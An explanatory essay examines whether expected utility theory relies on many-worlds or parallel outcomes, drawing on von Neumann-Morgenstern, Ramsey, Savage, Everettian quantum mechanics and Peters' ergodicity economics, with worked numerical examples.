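# Does expected utility require many worlds?

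## Expected utility and what it might be averaging over

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose between actions whose results are uncertain. It gives each available action a number, and the rule is to take an action with the highest number. The number is an average of how good the possible results would be, with each result weighted by its probability. Economists use the theory to explain behavior such as the demand for insurance, and many philosophers treat it as a standard of rational choice.

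An average usually combines several things that exist, such as the heights of the children in a class. But a person who makes a choice gets only one result. Philosophers and physicists have given quite different accounts of what expected utility averages over, and some of those accounts involve many universes.

### A walk and an umbrella

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a numerical example in which someone decides whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The two actions are taking the umbrella and leaving it at home, and the two states are rain and no rain. A state is a way things might be, as far as the walker can tell, that is outside the walker's control and that determines the outcome when combined with an action. The outcomes are what the walker ultimately cares about: being dry but encumbered, being wet, or being dry with both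 hands free. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how desirable the walker finds it.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 4 |

Taking the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should take it. In general, for an action A,

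EU(A) = Σ p(s) × u(A, s)

where the sum runs over the states s, p(s) is the probability of the state, and u(A, s) is the utility of the outcome that A produces in that state. Carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather, so one set of probabilities serves for both rows. Decision theorists disagree about cases in which the choice is itself evidence about the state, but the umbrella is not such a case.

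The 0.6 is most often a credence, the walker's degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. A walker with credence 0.6 in rain would be equally willing to bet on rain or on drawing a red ball from an urn with 60 red balls among 100. Other theorists use objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence supports, and the formula works with any of them. Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that if the walker knew for certain whether it would rain, the rule would reduce to choosing the action with the best outcome.

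### Why utility is not money

The formula needs utilities with meaningful differences between them, not just a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst. Suppose the walker's utilities were 8 for dry and free, 4 for dry and encumbered, and 2 for wet. The order is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, which reverses the recommendation.

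Decision theorists give utilities meaning through lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the example of someone choosing between three holidays, who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, and this person finds Bangkok exactly as attractive as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and changing it never alters which action has the highest expected utility.

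Utility measured this way can differ greatly from monetary value. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli discussed a ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, and so pays 10,000 ducats on average. He thought that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it but a poor man could not, because each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many.

Bernoulli's conclusion holds for almost any utility curve that flattens as wealth grows. If utility is the square root of total wealth, for example, someone whose whole fortune is 9,000 ducats has a utility of about 95 if they keep it. Buying the ticket would leave them with a utility of either 0 or about 141, an average of about 71, so they should decline. Someone with a million ducats has a utility of 1,000 if they don't buy and an average of about 1,000.5 if they do, so they should buy. Both people maximise expected utility.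 The utilities already reflect the poorer person's caution, and the theory makes no further deduction for risk.

### One outcome and an average

The walker who leaves the umbrella behind ends up with 0 or 10, never 4. The gap between expected utility and actual outcomes is starker when the stakes are high and the odds are long. *Expected Utility Maximization*, by Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, describes a donor who can either pay for a treatment that will certainly save one patient or send an existing medicine to 1,000 people who have a new strain of a disease. The medicine has a 1% chance of working on the new strain and saving all of them; otherwise it saves nobody. The second option saves ten lives in expectation, so it has ten times the expected utility of the first if utility is proportional to lives saved. Yet the donor who chooses it has a 99% chance of saving no one, and no possible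 outcome saves exactly ten people.

On the standard view, the probabilities in an expected utility calculation are weights on possibilities, only one of which turns out to be actual.

Another answer appeals to long runs of trials. A walker who met the same forecast on a thousand days and left the umbrella behind every time would average roughly 4 per walk. According to the law of large numbers, the probability that the average gain per trial lies within any chosen distance of the expected value approaches 1 as independent repetitions of the same gamble accumulate. In a long but finite run, the average is therefore very likely to be close to the expected value, though this is not guaranteed.

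Or the outcomes might all exist as branches of a single universe, with a wet walker on some and a dry walker on others. In the LessWrong post *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, Goetz recommends this picture as a way to see what the formula does. If two future selves are equally probable, then under the formula, giving one a utility of 10 and the other 0 is exactly as good as giving both 5. Someone who judges a society by its average welfare likewise ignores how evenly people share it.

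Some writers keep the many worlds but treat the weights as measures of how much the agent cares about what happens in each world, rather than as probabilities.

Finally, the probabilities may describe the agent's ignorance of something already settled. For example, the biology of the new strain settled whether the donor's medicine works on it before the donor had heard of it. A digit of pi that nobody has calculated is a purer case, since nothing could have made it different.

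### Determinism and a measurement with two results

Determinism is one of two ideas from physics that come up repeatedly in this dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines a world as deterministic if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Pierre-Simon Laplace's classic image of determinism is an intelligence that knows every force and position, and to which nothing, past or future, is uncertain.

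People inside such a world cannot fully predict it, because chaotic systems magnify tiny differences in their starting conditions and no finite creature could gather or process all the information needed. Whether it will rain tomorrow may therefore already be settled, even though the walker reasonably has a credence of 0.6 in rain.

The other idea is the branching universe of quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and, most physicists think, of everything made from them. An atom in a box can have a quantum state that extends over both the left and right halves. The state gives each half a number called an amplitude. The squared sizes of the amplitudes are the Born weights, say 1/3 for left and 2/3 for right. In ordinary quantum theory, these are the probabilities of finding the atom on each side when somebody looks.

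Interpretations of the theory disagree about what happens next. According to collapse theories, the measurement has one result, which occurs at random with the Born probabilities. The many-worlds view, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, has no such randomness. An undisturbed quantum state changes deterministically, and Everett applied the same law to the apparatus and the observer. After the measurement, there is a branch on which the apparatus reads "left" and an observer sees "left", and another on which the apparatus reads "right" and an observer sees "right". Interactions with the surroundings keep the two from affecting each other in practice. Describing only two branches is a simplification. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, holds that there is not even an approximate fact about how many branches exist, because the count depends on how finely one describes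 them.

Wallace defends the many-worlds view but concedes that it is controversial. He argues that its rivals, which add hidden variables to quantum mechanics or build in a physical collapse, have so far reproduced only a small part of what the unmodified theory predicts. Critics press hardest on probability. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) objects that a defender cannot set aside the odd branches as improbable while still trying to explain what probability is.

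If "left" and "right" are both certain to occur, it is unclear what has a probability of 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) notes that an observer who knows the quantum state in advance need not be ignorant of anything relevant. The usual reading of probability in a deterministic world, as ignorance of the facts, therefore has no obvious application.

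Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, replies with a card game. A dealer shuffles the four aces and gives one to each of four players. Somebody is certain to get the ace of spades, yet each player has a probability of 1/4 of getting it. Baxter argues that, similarly, both results of a measurement exist, but each later observer has a record of only one. The comparison is imperfect because there are four players before the deal but only one observer before the measurement. It also doesn't explain the values of the probabilities, so Baxter adds the Born probabilities as a postulate, remarking that collapse theories have to do the same.

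### Meaning, justification and choice

Whether expected utility needs many worlds is really three questions, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another.

The expected utility formula does not presuppose many worlds for its meaning. Decision theorists speak of "states of the world", but the standard definitions assume that exactly one state obtains. Leonard Savage, who built the most influential version of the theory in the 1950s, also distinguished "small world" from "grand world" problems. As Thoma explains, these are coarser and finer descriptions of one agent's decision and do not involve other universes.

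The states can, though, be replaced with branches, as the physicist David Deutsch did in 1999. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, sets out both versions. Savage's agent does not know which state obtains, while Deutsch's agent knows that every branch will exist and chooses which rewards go to which branch. The formula for expected utility is the same in both. Greaves, in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, interprets the weights in Deutsch's version as degrees of care for one's future branches, also without changing the formula. This is fairly good evidence that the formula does not commit us to any number of outcomes; any such commitment must come from an interpretation of the probabilities.

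Someone can accept all that and still ask why the donor, who will make this choice once, should go by an average. The philosopher David Papineau, whom Price quotes, observed that people want the results themselves, not merely to have made them probable, and that philosophers have found no agreed reason why people should choose by the probabilities anyway. Price finds this less mysterious. He thinks a probability simply is a guide for deciding in ignorance, much as a map is a guide for finding water, and that it makes little sense to adopt the map and then ask why one should follow it. Some theorems, the best known being von Neumann and Morgenstern's, also derive the rule from axioms about preference, without any reference to branches.

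Many worlds could still give expected utility real outcomes to average over, since every outcome would occur on some branch, but this helps only where the branches differ. If the donor's medicine cannot work on the new strain, it fails on practically every branch, so the 1% does not describe a spread of real outcomes.

The remaining question is whether the existence of other branches would change what one ought to choose. In a variant of the donor's case, a quantum measurement with a Born weight of 0.01 for success decides whether the thousand people live. If there is only one world, they will very probably all die. If the many-worlds view is right, they are certain to survive on some branches and die on the others, and a donor might feel that this is a different sort of gamble, or hardly a gamble at all.

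Several writers think the donor should choose as before. The essay *ethical implications of the quantum multiverse* argues that our decisions should stay the same and that only our feelings about events might shift. Literary Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes* likewise finds that the extra worlds matter much less than one might guess. Anyone who cares about branches in proportion to their Born weights will make the same choices as someone who believes in collapse.

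Price disputes that one must care in that proportion. The many-worlds view, he writes in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, "reifies what the one-branch model treats as mere possibilia", and real people can have claims that merely possible people lack. A chooser might reasonably refuse to accept suffering on some branches for the sake of large gains on others. Price does not object to expected utility in a single world, where nobody knows which future will be the actual one, but he has doubts about it when all the futures are actual and that uncertainty is gone.

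## The standard reading, in which one agent does not know which outcome will occur

Price's doubts were about a universe in which every future is actual. Economists and statisticians built the standard theory for a case his doubts do not cover, in which one agent faces one future and does not know which it will be. They started with that agent's preferences and derived utilities from them, and later probabilities too. If expected utility relied on parallel outcomes, that reliance would have to come from the assumptions about preference.

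Utility needed such a derivation because, by the early twentieth century, many economists had stopped believing it was a quantity. Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" held that people's choices are the only secure evidence about utility, and that choices reveal only an order. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, but so do 100, 0 and −8, in an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. As the umbrella case showed, numbers in the same order can lead to opposite advice, so expected utility needs more than an order.

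In their 1944 book on game theory, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered the ordinalists by considering choices that involve chance. They imagined offering the drinker either a cup of coffee or a fifty-fifty chance of tea or milk. If the drinker takes the coffee, that choice shows that the step up from milk to coffee is bigger than the step up from coffee to tea, without anyone having to ask how strongly the drinker feels about each drink.

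### The four axioms

To turn this test into a full system of measurement, von Neumann and Morgenstern needed the drinker's preferences to be consistent in certain ways. A ≻ B means the agent prefers A to B, A ∼ B means the agent is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B means the agent likes A at least as much as B. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Modern presentations, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, use four axioms, in which A, B and C can be outcomes or lotteries.

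| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | The agent can compare any two options, if only to call them equally good. |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | The comparisons line up in a single order. |
| Continuity | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then B ∼ pA + (1 − p)C for some p between 0 and 1 | Some gamble on the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle. |
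| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p above 0 | Mixing the same third thing into both options, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was. |

By independence, someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee should like "tea on heads, milk on tails" at least as much as "coffee on heads, milk on tails".

The theory also has a background assumption, Reduction, which some authors list as a fifth axiom. A lottery can have other lotteries as prizes, and the agent must treat such a compound lottery as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought this was the part of their theory that came closest to excluding a taste for gambling for its own sake, since a person who enjoys suspense may well prefer two draws to one. They kept the assumption because they found it plausible given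 the psychology available to economists at the time.

### Building a utility function

Suppose the drinker ranks tea first, then coffee, then water, then milk. As in the holiday example, tea gets a utility of 1 and milk gets 0. Continuity implies that some gamble between tea and milk is exactly as good as getting coffee for certain. If the chance of tea in that gamble is 60 percent, the utility of coffee is 0.6. Independence ensures that a larger chance of tea is always better than a smaller one, so only one chance of tea makes the gamble exactly as good as coffee. Water might get a utility of 0.2 in the same way.

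A similar comparison gives the utility of a drink outside this range. If the drinker prefers hot chocolate to tea, and finds tea exactly as good as an even chance of hot chocolate or milk, then hot chocolate must have a utility of 2, because tea has a utility of 1 and milk has a utility of 0.

So far the utilities only mark points of indifference. With independence, they can also rank gambles that the drinker has not yet considered. Take a lottery L that gives an even chance of coffee or water. Coffee is exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of tea, so by independence, putting that gamble in the place of the coffee makes L neither better nor worse. The same goes for replacing the water with a 0.2 chance of tea. Every path through L now ends in tea or milk, and the overall chance of tea is

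0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

L is therefore exactly as good as a 40 percent chance of tea. Another lottery, M, gives tea with probability 0.3, coffee with probability 0.1 and milk with probability 0.6. The same replacements turn M into a 36 percent chance of tea (0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.36), so the drinker must prefer L.

Nothing in this depends on the particular numbers. Let a lottery give outcome Oᵢ with probability pᵢ, and let each Oᵢ be exactly as good as a chance u(Oᵢ) of the best outcome, with the worst outcome as the alternative. Then

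L ∼ (Σ pᵢ u(Oᵢ)) Best + (1 − Σ pᵢ u(Oᵢ)) Worst.

The expected utility of L is the sum Σ pᵢ u(Oᵢ). On a scale from 0 to 1, it equals the probability of the best outcome in a simple lottery that the agent likes exactly as much as L. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences obey the axioms ranks lotteries by the expectation of some utility function. Conversely, any agent who ranks lotteries this way obeys the axioms.

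If we set tea at 10 and milk at 2 instead of 1 and 0, the same points of indifference put coffee at 6.8 and water at 3.6. The expected utility of L is then 5.2 and that of M is 4.88, so L still ranks higher. Two functions u and u′ that both rank every lottery correctly by expectation can differ only in this way, with u′ = au + b for some positive number a and some number b. Such a change leaves the ratios between gaps the same, so on both scales the gap between tea and coffee is two thirds of the gap between coffee and milk. But tea has five times the utility of milk only on the second scale, so that ratio comes from the choice of scale, not from the drinker's preferences.

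Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared the measurement of utility with the history of measuring temperature. At first, people could say only that one body felt warmer than another. Thermometers then gave meaning to the size of a difference in temperature, and thermodynamics later supplied an absolute zero. On their account, the size of a difference in utility also has meaning, but utility does not yet have an absolute zero.

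### What the average is an average of

None of these premises mentions a second universe or a copy of the agent. Completeness and transitivity concern how one person compares options, and they would make sense even for someone who never faced uncertainty. Continuity concerns how large a chance of tea that person would accept in exchange for a guaranteed coffee. Reduction only involves multiplying chances.

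The independence axiom does not assume that more than one outcome occurs. It is the axiom most likely to seem to, because it combines C with A and then the same C with B, but a lottery over tea and milk yields only one of them. When von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced these combinations, they stressed that the alternatives are mutually exclusive and that one of them is certain to occur. They also used this point to support the axioms, since things that never occur together cannot enhance or spoil each other.

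The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms apply to any collection of things that someone can rank and mix in proportions. In *Expected utility theory from the frequentist perspective*, Hu applied parallel axioms to infinite sequences in which each outcome has a limiting relative frequency, and showed that each is an exact translation of a von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom. A sequence contains many outcomes, whereas a lottery yields one, but the same expected utility formula results. Someone who believes in branching universes could likewise read the probability p as the weight of a branch, though the independence axiom might then need a new defence. The theorem therefore allows outcomes to coexist, but its proof does not assume that they do.

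The word "average" accurately describes the arithmetic, since the weights sum to 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern likened mixing two prospects to finding the center of gravity of two masses. The calculation is the same, and both masses exist, but von Neumann and Morgenstern cautioned that two operations can share a name and a mathematical form without being the same operation.

They also asked whether they had begged the question, since they had derived mathematical expectation from axioms that don't seem to contain it. They answered that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". The theorist chooses the numbers for coffee and water so that their average, weighted by probability, reproduces the drinker's preferences, rather than averaging amounts of utility that already exist in various futures.

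Most decision theorists now use "utility" for a measure of preference, so coffee's utility of 0.6 represents how the drinker, before the draw, compares coffee with a gamble on tea. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, used the word to mean pleasure or happiness. A future self can have more or less of that, so the older meaning encourages readers to picture two later versions of the drinker, one with coffee and 0.6 units of utility and the other with water and 0.2.

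Expected utility can rank options differently from the average hours of pleasure that a person's possible future selves enjoy. Suppose someone prefers four certain hours of pleasure to an even chance of ten hours or none. If ten hours has a utility of 1 and no hours a utility of 0, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so four hours must have a utility above 0.5. The gamble gives more hours on average, five rather than four, but the certain four hours have the higher expected utility because this person prefers them.

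Another obstacle to the picture is that the utility scale can't be compared between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* gives the example of two people who rank all holidays, and all lotteries over holidays, in the same order. For one of them the holidays range from living hell to a dream come true, and for the other from bad to quite bad, yet the same utility function represents both people's preferences. If the future coffee drinker and the future water drinker each had a separate utility scale, the theorem would provide no common unit for averaging their utilities. L can be ranked because one person, before the draw, has preferences that cover both drinks.

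### Long runs as a source of probabilities

Many outcomes do enter the 1944 theory in its interpretation of probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in their lotteries as long-run frequencies. They wanted a numerical measure of one person's preferences and thought subjective estimates of probability were no foundation for it. On this reading, a 60 percent chance of tea means that the device pours tea in about 60 percent of a long series of uses.

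The long series defines the numerical probability, but the drinker is not choosing a series, since the drinker presses the button once and gets one glass. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed placing all the events under comparison at a single standard moment in the near future, to avoid questions about the timing of rewards. So on their account, nobody who ranks two lotteries is ranking two lifetimes of drinks. They also did not insist on frequencies, and remarked in a footnote that anyone who objected to them could write axioms for probability and preference together.

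Such axioms would be useful because many decisions have no long-run frequencies to rely on. For example, a hiker judging whether a particular bridge will hold has no record of how often it has held their weight.

### Ramsey's method

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already shown, in 1926, how to obtain both sets of numbers from one person's preferences. He needed a substitute for a fair coin that didn't require assuming anyone knew its chances, so he looked for what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth or falsity makes no difference to the agent. An example might be that the number of stars is even. Call it N, and offer the drinker a choice between "tea if N, milk if not" and "milk if N, tea if not". A drinker who prefers tea would choose the first option if she thought N more likely than not, and the second if she thought it less likely. Indifference therefore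 shows a credence of exactly 1/2.

According to *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Ramsey used neutral propositions to measure degrees of preference, then used these to measure degrees of belief. Anything as good as "tea if N, milk if not" has a utility of 1/2. Anything as good as an equal gamble between that and milk has a utility of 1/4, and repeating the procedure fills in the scale as finely as one likes.

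Now take any proposition X, and suppose the agent finds a certain prize a exactly as good as "b if X, c if not". Then

u(a) = Cr(X) × u(b) + (1 − Cr(X)) × u(c),

where Cr(X) is the agent's credence in X. Rearranging gives

Cr(X) = (u(a) − u(c)) / (u(b) − u(c)).

Suppose the drinker is planning a walk, and finds coffee for certain exactly as good as "tea if it rains, milk if it doesn't". The drinker's credence in rain is then (0.6 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.6. Other prizes should give the same credence. For example, "coffee if it rains, water if it doesn't" should be exactly as good as something with a utility of 0.44, because (0.44 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) is also 0.6. If one pair of prizes gave 0.6 and another gave 0.8, no single credence and utility function could fit the drinker's preferences. The method assumes that rain doesn't change how much the drinker wants each drink, but for some people it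 does change how much they want tea.

### Savage's states and acts

Ramsey gave no full proof, and the version that most influenced economists is Leonard Savage's. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) used "world" to mean simply "the object about which the person is concerned", and his examples range from a single egg to the entire history of the universe. A state is a description of that object that leaves out nothing relevant, and the true state is the one that obtains. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

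Savage illustrated this with a cook who finds five good eggs broken into a bowl and a sixth, unbroken and possibly rotten, beside it. The table lists Savage's outcomes, each followed by a utility that is only illustrative.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet: 10 | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed: 0 |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 9 | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 7 |
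| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed: 6 | five-egg omelet: 8 |

If the cook has credence g that the egg is good, the bowl has an expected utility of 10g, the saucer 7 + 2g, and throwing the egg away 8 − 2g. The bowl is best when g is above 0.875, and throwing the egg away is best when g is below 0.25. A cook with these utilities who chooses the saucer therefore reveals a credence between 0.25 and 0.875. The egg was already good or rotten before the cook walked in, and the table has two columns because the cook does not know which.

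To measure credences more exactly, Savage compared bets with the same prize. Suppose the walker would rather win the prize if it rains than if a coin lands heads. By Savage's definition, the walker then regards rain as more probable than heads. Now suppose the walker considers each of the sixteen possible sequences of four coin tosses equally good to bet on. If the walker prefers a bet on rain to a bet on any nine of the sequences, but prefers a bet on ten of them to a bet on rain, the walker's credence in rain lies between 9/16 and 10/16, or 0.5625 and 0.625. Using more tosses narrows the range.

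Savage proved that if an agent's preferences obey his axioms, comparisons of this sort fit exactly one probability function. He could then use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to obtain the utilities. The counterpart of independence in his system is the sure-thing principle, which he introduced with the example of a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. The argument works even though only one candidate will win.

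Savage's proof needs a vast number of imaginary acts because it assumes preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. If the consequences mention the weather, as they must when the weather affects their value, some acts yield "lemonade on a hot day" in a state where the day is cold. Critics reasonably ask why anybody should have preferences about such acts. But nobody supposes that these combinations exist somewhere, and the number of entries in a decision table is a poor guide to what exists.

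### Whether the numbers describe anything in the agent

If the walker's preferences obey all the axioms, the walker might really have a credence of 0.6 and a set of utilities, which together cause the choice of the umbrella. Or the numbers might only summarise what the walker would choose. *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (Dietrich and List 2016) calls these views mentalism and behaviourism, and defends mentalism. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha 2016) says that philosophers typically take the mentalist view and economists the behaviourist one. Economists often say that people choose as if they were maximising expected utility, whatever is going on in their heads.

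The difference affects what the theorem can justify. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the usual argument, which starts from the premise that a rational agent's preferences obey the axioms. By the theorem, some utility function then represents those preferences, meaning that the agent ranks lotteries by the expectation of that function. The next step is that this function is the agent's true utility function, and the conclusion is that a rational agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

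The argument depends on the premise about the true utility function. For a behaviorist, the premise is true by definition, since there is no other utility for the function to match. This makes the conclusion secure but leaves it with little content, because "maximise expected utility" then just means "have preferences that obey the axioms". A mentalist has to argue for the premise, because the same choices can have different explanations. The person who chose four certain hours of pleasure may care less about each additional hour, or may value every hour equally and dislike risk. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* makes the related point that several variants of expected utility theory determine the same preferences but are not all psychologically equivalent.

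Behaviorists have their own difficulties, because choices are imperfect evidence of preferences. Someone may choose an apple over a banana only because they wrongly believe the banana is made of wax. Offering people a choice can also change what they believe. For example, Ramsey's method might call for a choice between peace in Syria and a gamble that gives peace in Syria if the number of stars is even and the ability to play the piano if it is odd. Anyone who took this offer seriously would already have learned something very surprising about the world.

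The problem is sharper in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, which does without Savage's impossible acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*, two probability functions can then fit the same preferences but differ on which of two propositions is more likely. If there is nothing to belief beyond preferences, an agent with those preferences has no definite opinion about which is more likely. A mentalist can reply that the agent may have an opinion that the preferences don't reveal.

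These arguments have not produced agreement. Okasha concludes that mentalism is better for describing behavior, but that decision theory needs the behaviorist reading when it is used to give advice. *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* defends the behaviorist reading even for explaining what people do, arguing that the mentalist reading makes doubtful claims about the causes of choice and so fails to cover many deliberate decisions. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) are more skeptical overall, and argue that representation theorems can neither define credences and utilities nor justify expected utility.

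Neither mentalists nor behaviorists need the outcomes to coexist. For behaviorists, the average summarises a pattern of choices. For mentalists, it combines beliefs and desires that the agent really has when choosing, even though most of the outcomes they concern will never occur.

### Why anyone should obey the axioms

All these theorems establish only what follows for an agent whose preferences obey the axioms, and the axioms need a separate defence.

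The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and currently has C. This person will pay a penny to swap C for B, a second penny to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, and so ends up with C again but three pence poorer.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that this simple version fails against an agent who sees the whole series of offers coming. Such an agent will realise that accepting the second swap leads to the third, and will stop at B, having paid one penny for an exchange worth making. But a better-designed series of offers leaves even this agent with A minus a penny, when it could have kept A without paying. Similar traps exist for almost any preferences that violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Few people will ever meet such a trap, but the objection to these preferences is that they would lead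 an agent to follow a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another available plan.

Completeness is harder to defend. Rationality does not obviously require a person to be able to compare teaching two more people to read with helping two more people live to sixty. Behaviorists need almost no argument for the axiom, because a person who has to choose will choose something. Mentalists often reject it and require only that the gaps in a person's preferences could be filled without violating the other axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also had doubts about completeness. They noted that a theory is still possible without it, but that utility then becomes a list of several numbers instead of one.

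Critics of continuity usually object that no chance of death, however small, could be worth accepting for ten dollars, and defenders usually reply that people accept such a chance when they cross the road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence has drawn the most criticism, much of it prompted by a pair of gambles that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Other conditions serve mainly to make the proofs work. For example, Ramsey's method fails for an agent who has no neutral proposition with a credence of 1/2, and it is hard to see why a rational agent would have to have one.

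Savage compared his postulates with the laws of logic and said that he used them chiefly "to police my own decisions for consistency". He imagined a critic who seldom makes mistakes in logic but whose tastes break the postulates, and who sees no reason to give up those tastes for somebody else's theory. Savage admitted that he could not really refute this critic. He reported only that whenever he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and that on reflection at least one of the three preferences disappeared.

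## The charge that expected utility averages over parallel universes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Ramsey and Savage all had in mind an agent who will get one outcome. The physicist Ole Peters thinks that taking an expectation brings in the other outcomes anyway. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) writes that expected utility theory averages a model of his psychology over a multiverse, "but I do not live spread out across a multiverse". He and his collaborators propose an alternative, ergodicity economics, in which people should judge a gamble by how fast it would make their wealth grow over time.

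### An average over copies and an average over time

Peters traces the problem to 1654, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game of dice. They gave each player the expectation of his winnings, which meant listing every way the game could have ended. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2010) describes this as a revolutionary use of parallel universes. One imagines many equally likely universes alongside the actual one, and the probability of an event is the proportion of them in which it happens. Peters objects that a gambler cannot collect winnings from these other universes. He does not claim that they exist, and his argument does not rely on quantum mechanics.

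The mean over all the copies at one moment is the ensemble average. Peters thinks it matters to a gambler in only two situations. Many people might play independently and share their winnings, so that each takes home roughly the mean. Or the ensemble average might equal the time average, which is what one player gets per round over a long run. A quantity for which the two averages agree is ergodic. In symbols, f is ergodic if

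lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫ f(ω(t)) dt = ∫ f(ω) P(ω) dω.

The left side follows a single system through its successive states ω(t), and the right side takes all possible states at once and weights them by their probabilities.

The idea comes from the physics of gases. The pressure on a container's wall is an average over time of the force of molecules hitting it, but nobody can track the molecules. Ludwig Boltzmann and James Clerk Maxwell instead averaged over the molecules' possible arrangements, which works for a gas in equilibrium. Wealth is rarely in equilibrium because it tends to grow or shrink, so Peters sees no reason to expect the same method to work for wealth.

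### The coin

Peters invented his best-known example for a short talk in London in 2011, as he recalls on the blog Ergodicity economics. In each round, a player stakes their whole wealth on the toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails.

One toss multiplies wealth by 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05 on average, so mean wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who gets equal numbers of heads and tails loses 10% every two rounds. This is equivalent to multiplying wealth by √0.9, or about 0.949, each round.

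The economist Roger Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, works through two rounds for a player who starts with $100. The player ends with $225 a quarter of the time, $90 half of the time and $36 a quarter of the time. The mean is $110.25, although three players in four have lost money. The gap then widens quickly:

| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 |
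| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, the mean is about 131 times the starting wealth and the median about 0.005 times. A player needs at least 56 heads to make a profit, and the chance of that is about 14%. More than half of the mean comes from players who toss 71 heads or more, and only about 16 players in a million do so. A thousand players who pooled their money would still usually end up far below the mean. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) notes that the size of the pool needed to get close to the mean grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

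### The growth-rate rule

To find what happens to one player in the long run, let rᵢ be the factor by which wealth changes in round i. After T rounds,

W(T) = W(0) × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T.

The average factor per round is the T-th root of the product of the r's. As T grows, the share of rounds with each result approaches its probability, so if result n has probability pₙ and factor rₙ, the average factor approaches the product of the terms rₙ^pₙ. The logarithm of that product is the long-run growth rate:

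g = Σ pₙ ln rₙ.

For the coin, g = 0.5 × ln 1.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.6, or about −0.053, which corresponds to the factor of 0.949. Because g is negative, the player should refuse.

Since ln r is the change in log wealth over a round, g is also the expected change in log wealth. For gambles that multiply wealth, maximising long-run growth is therefore the same as maximising expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, which Daniel Bernoulli favored in 1738. Averaging r first and then taking the logarithm gives ln 1.05, or about +0.049, which leads to the opposite choice.

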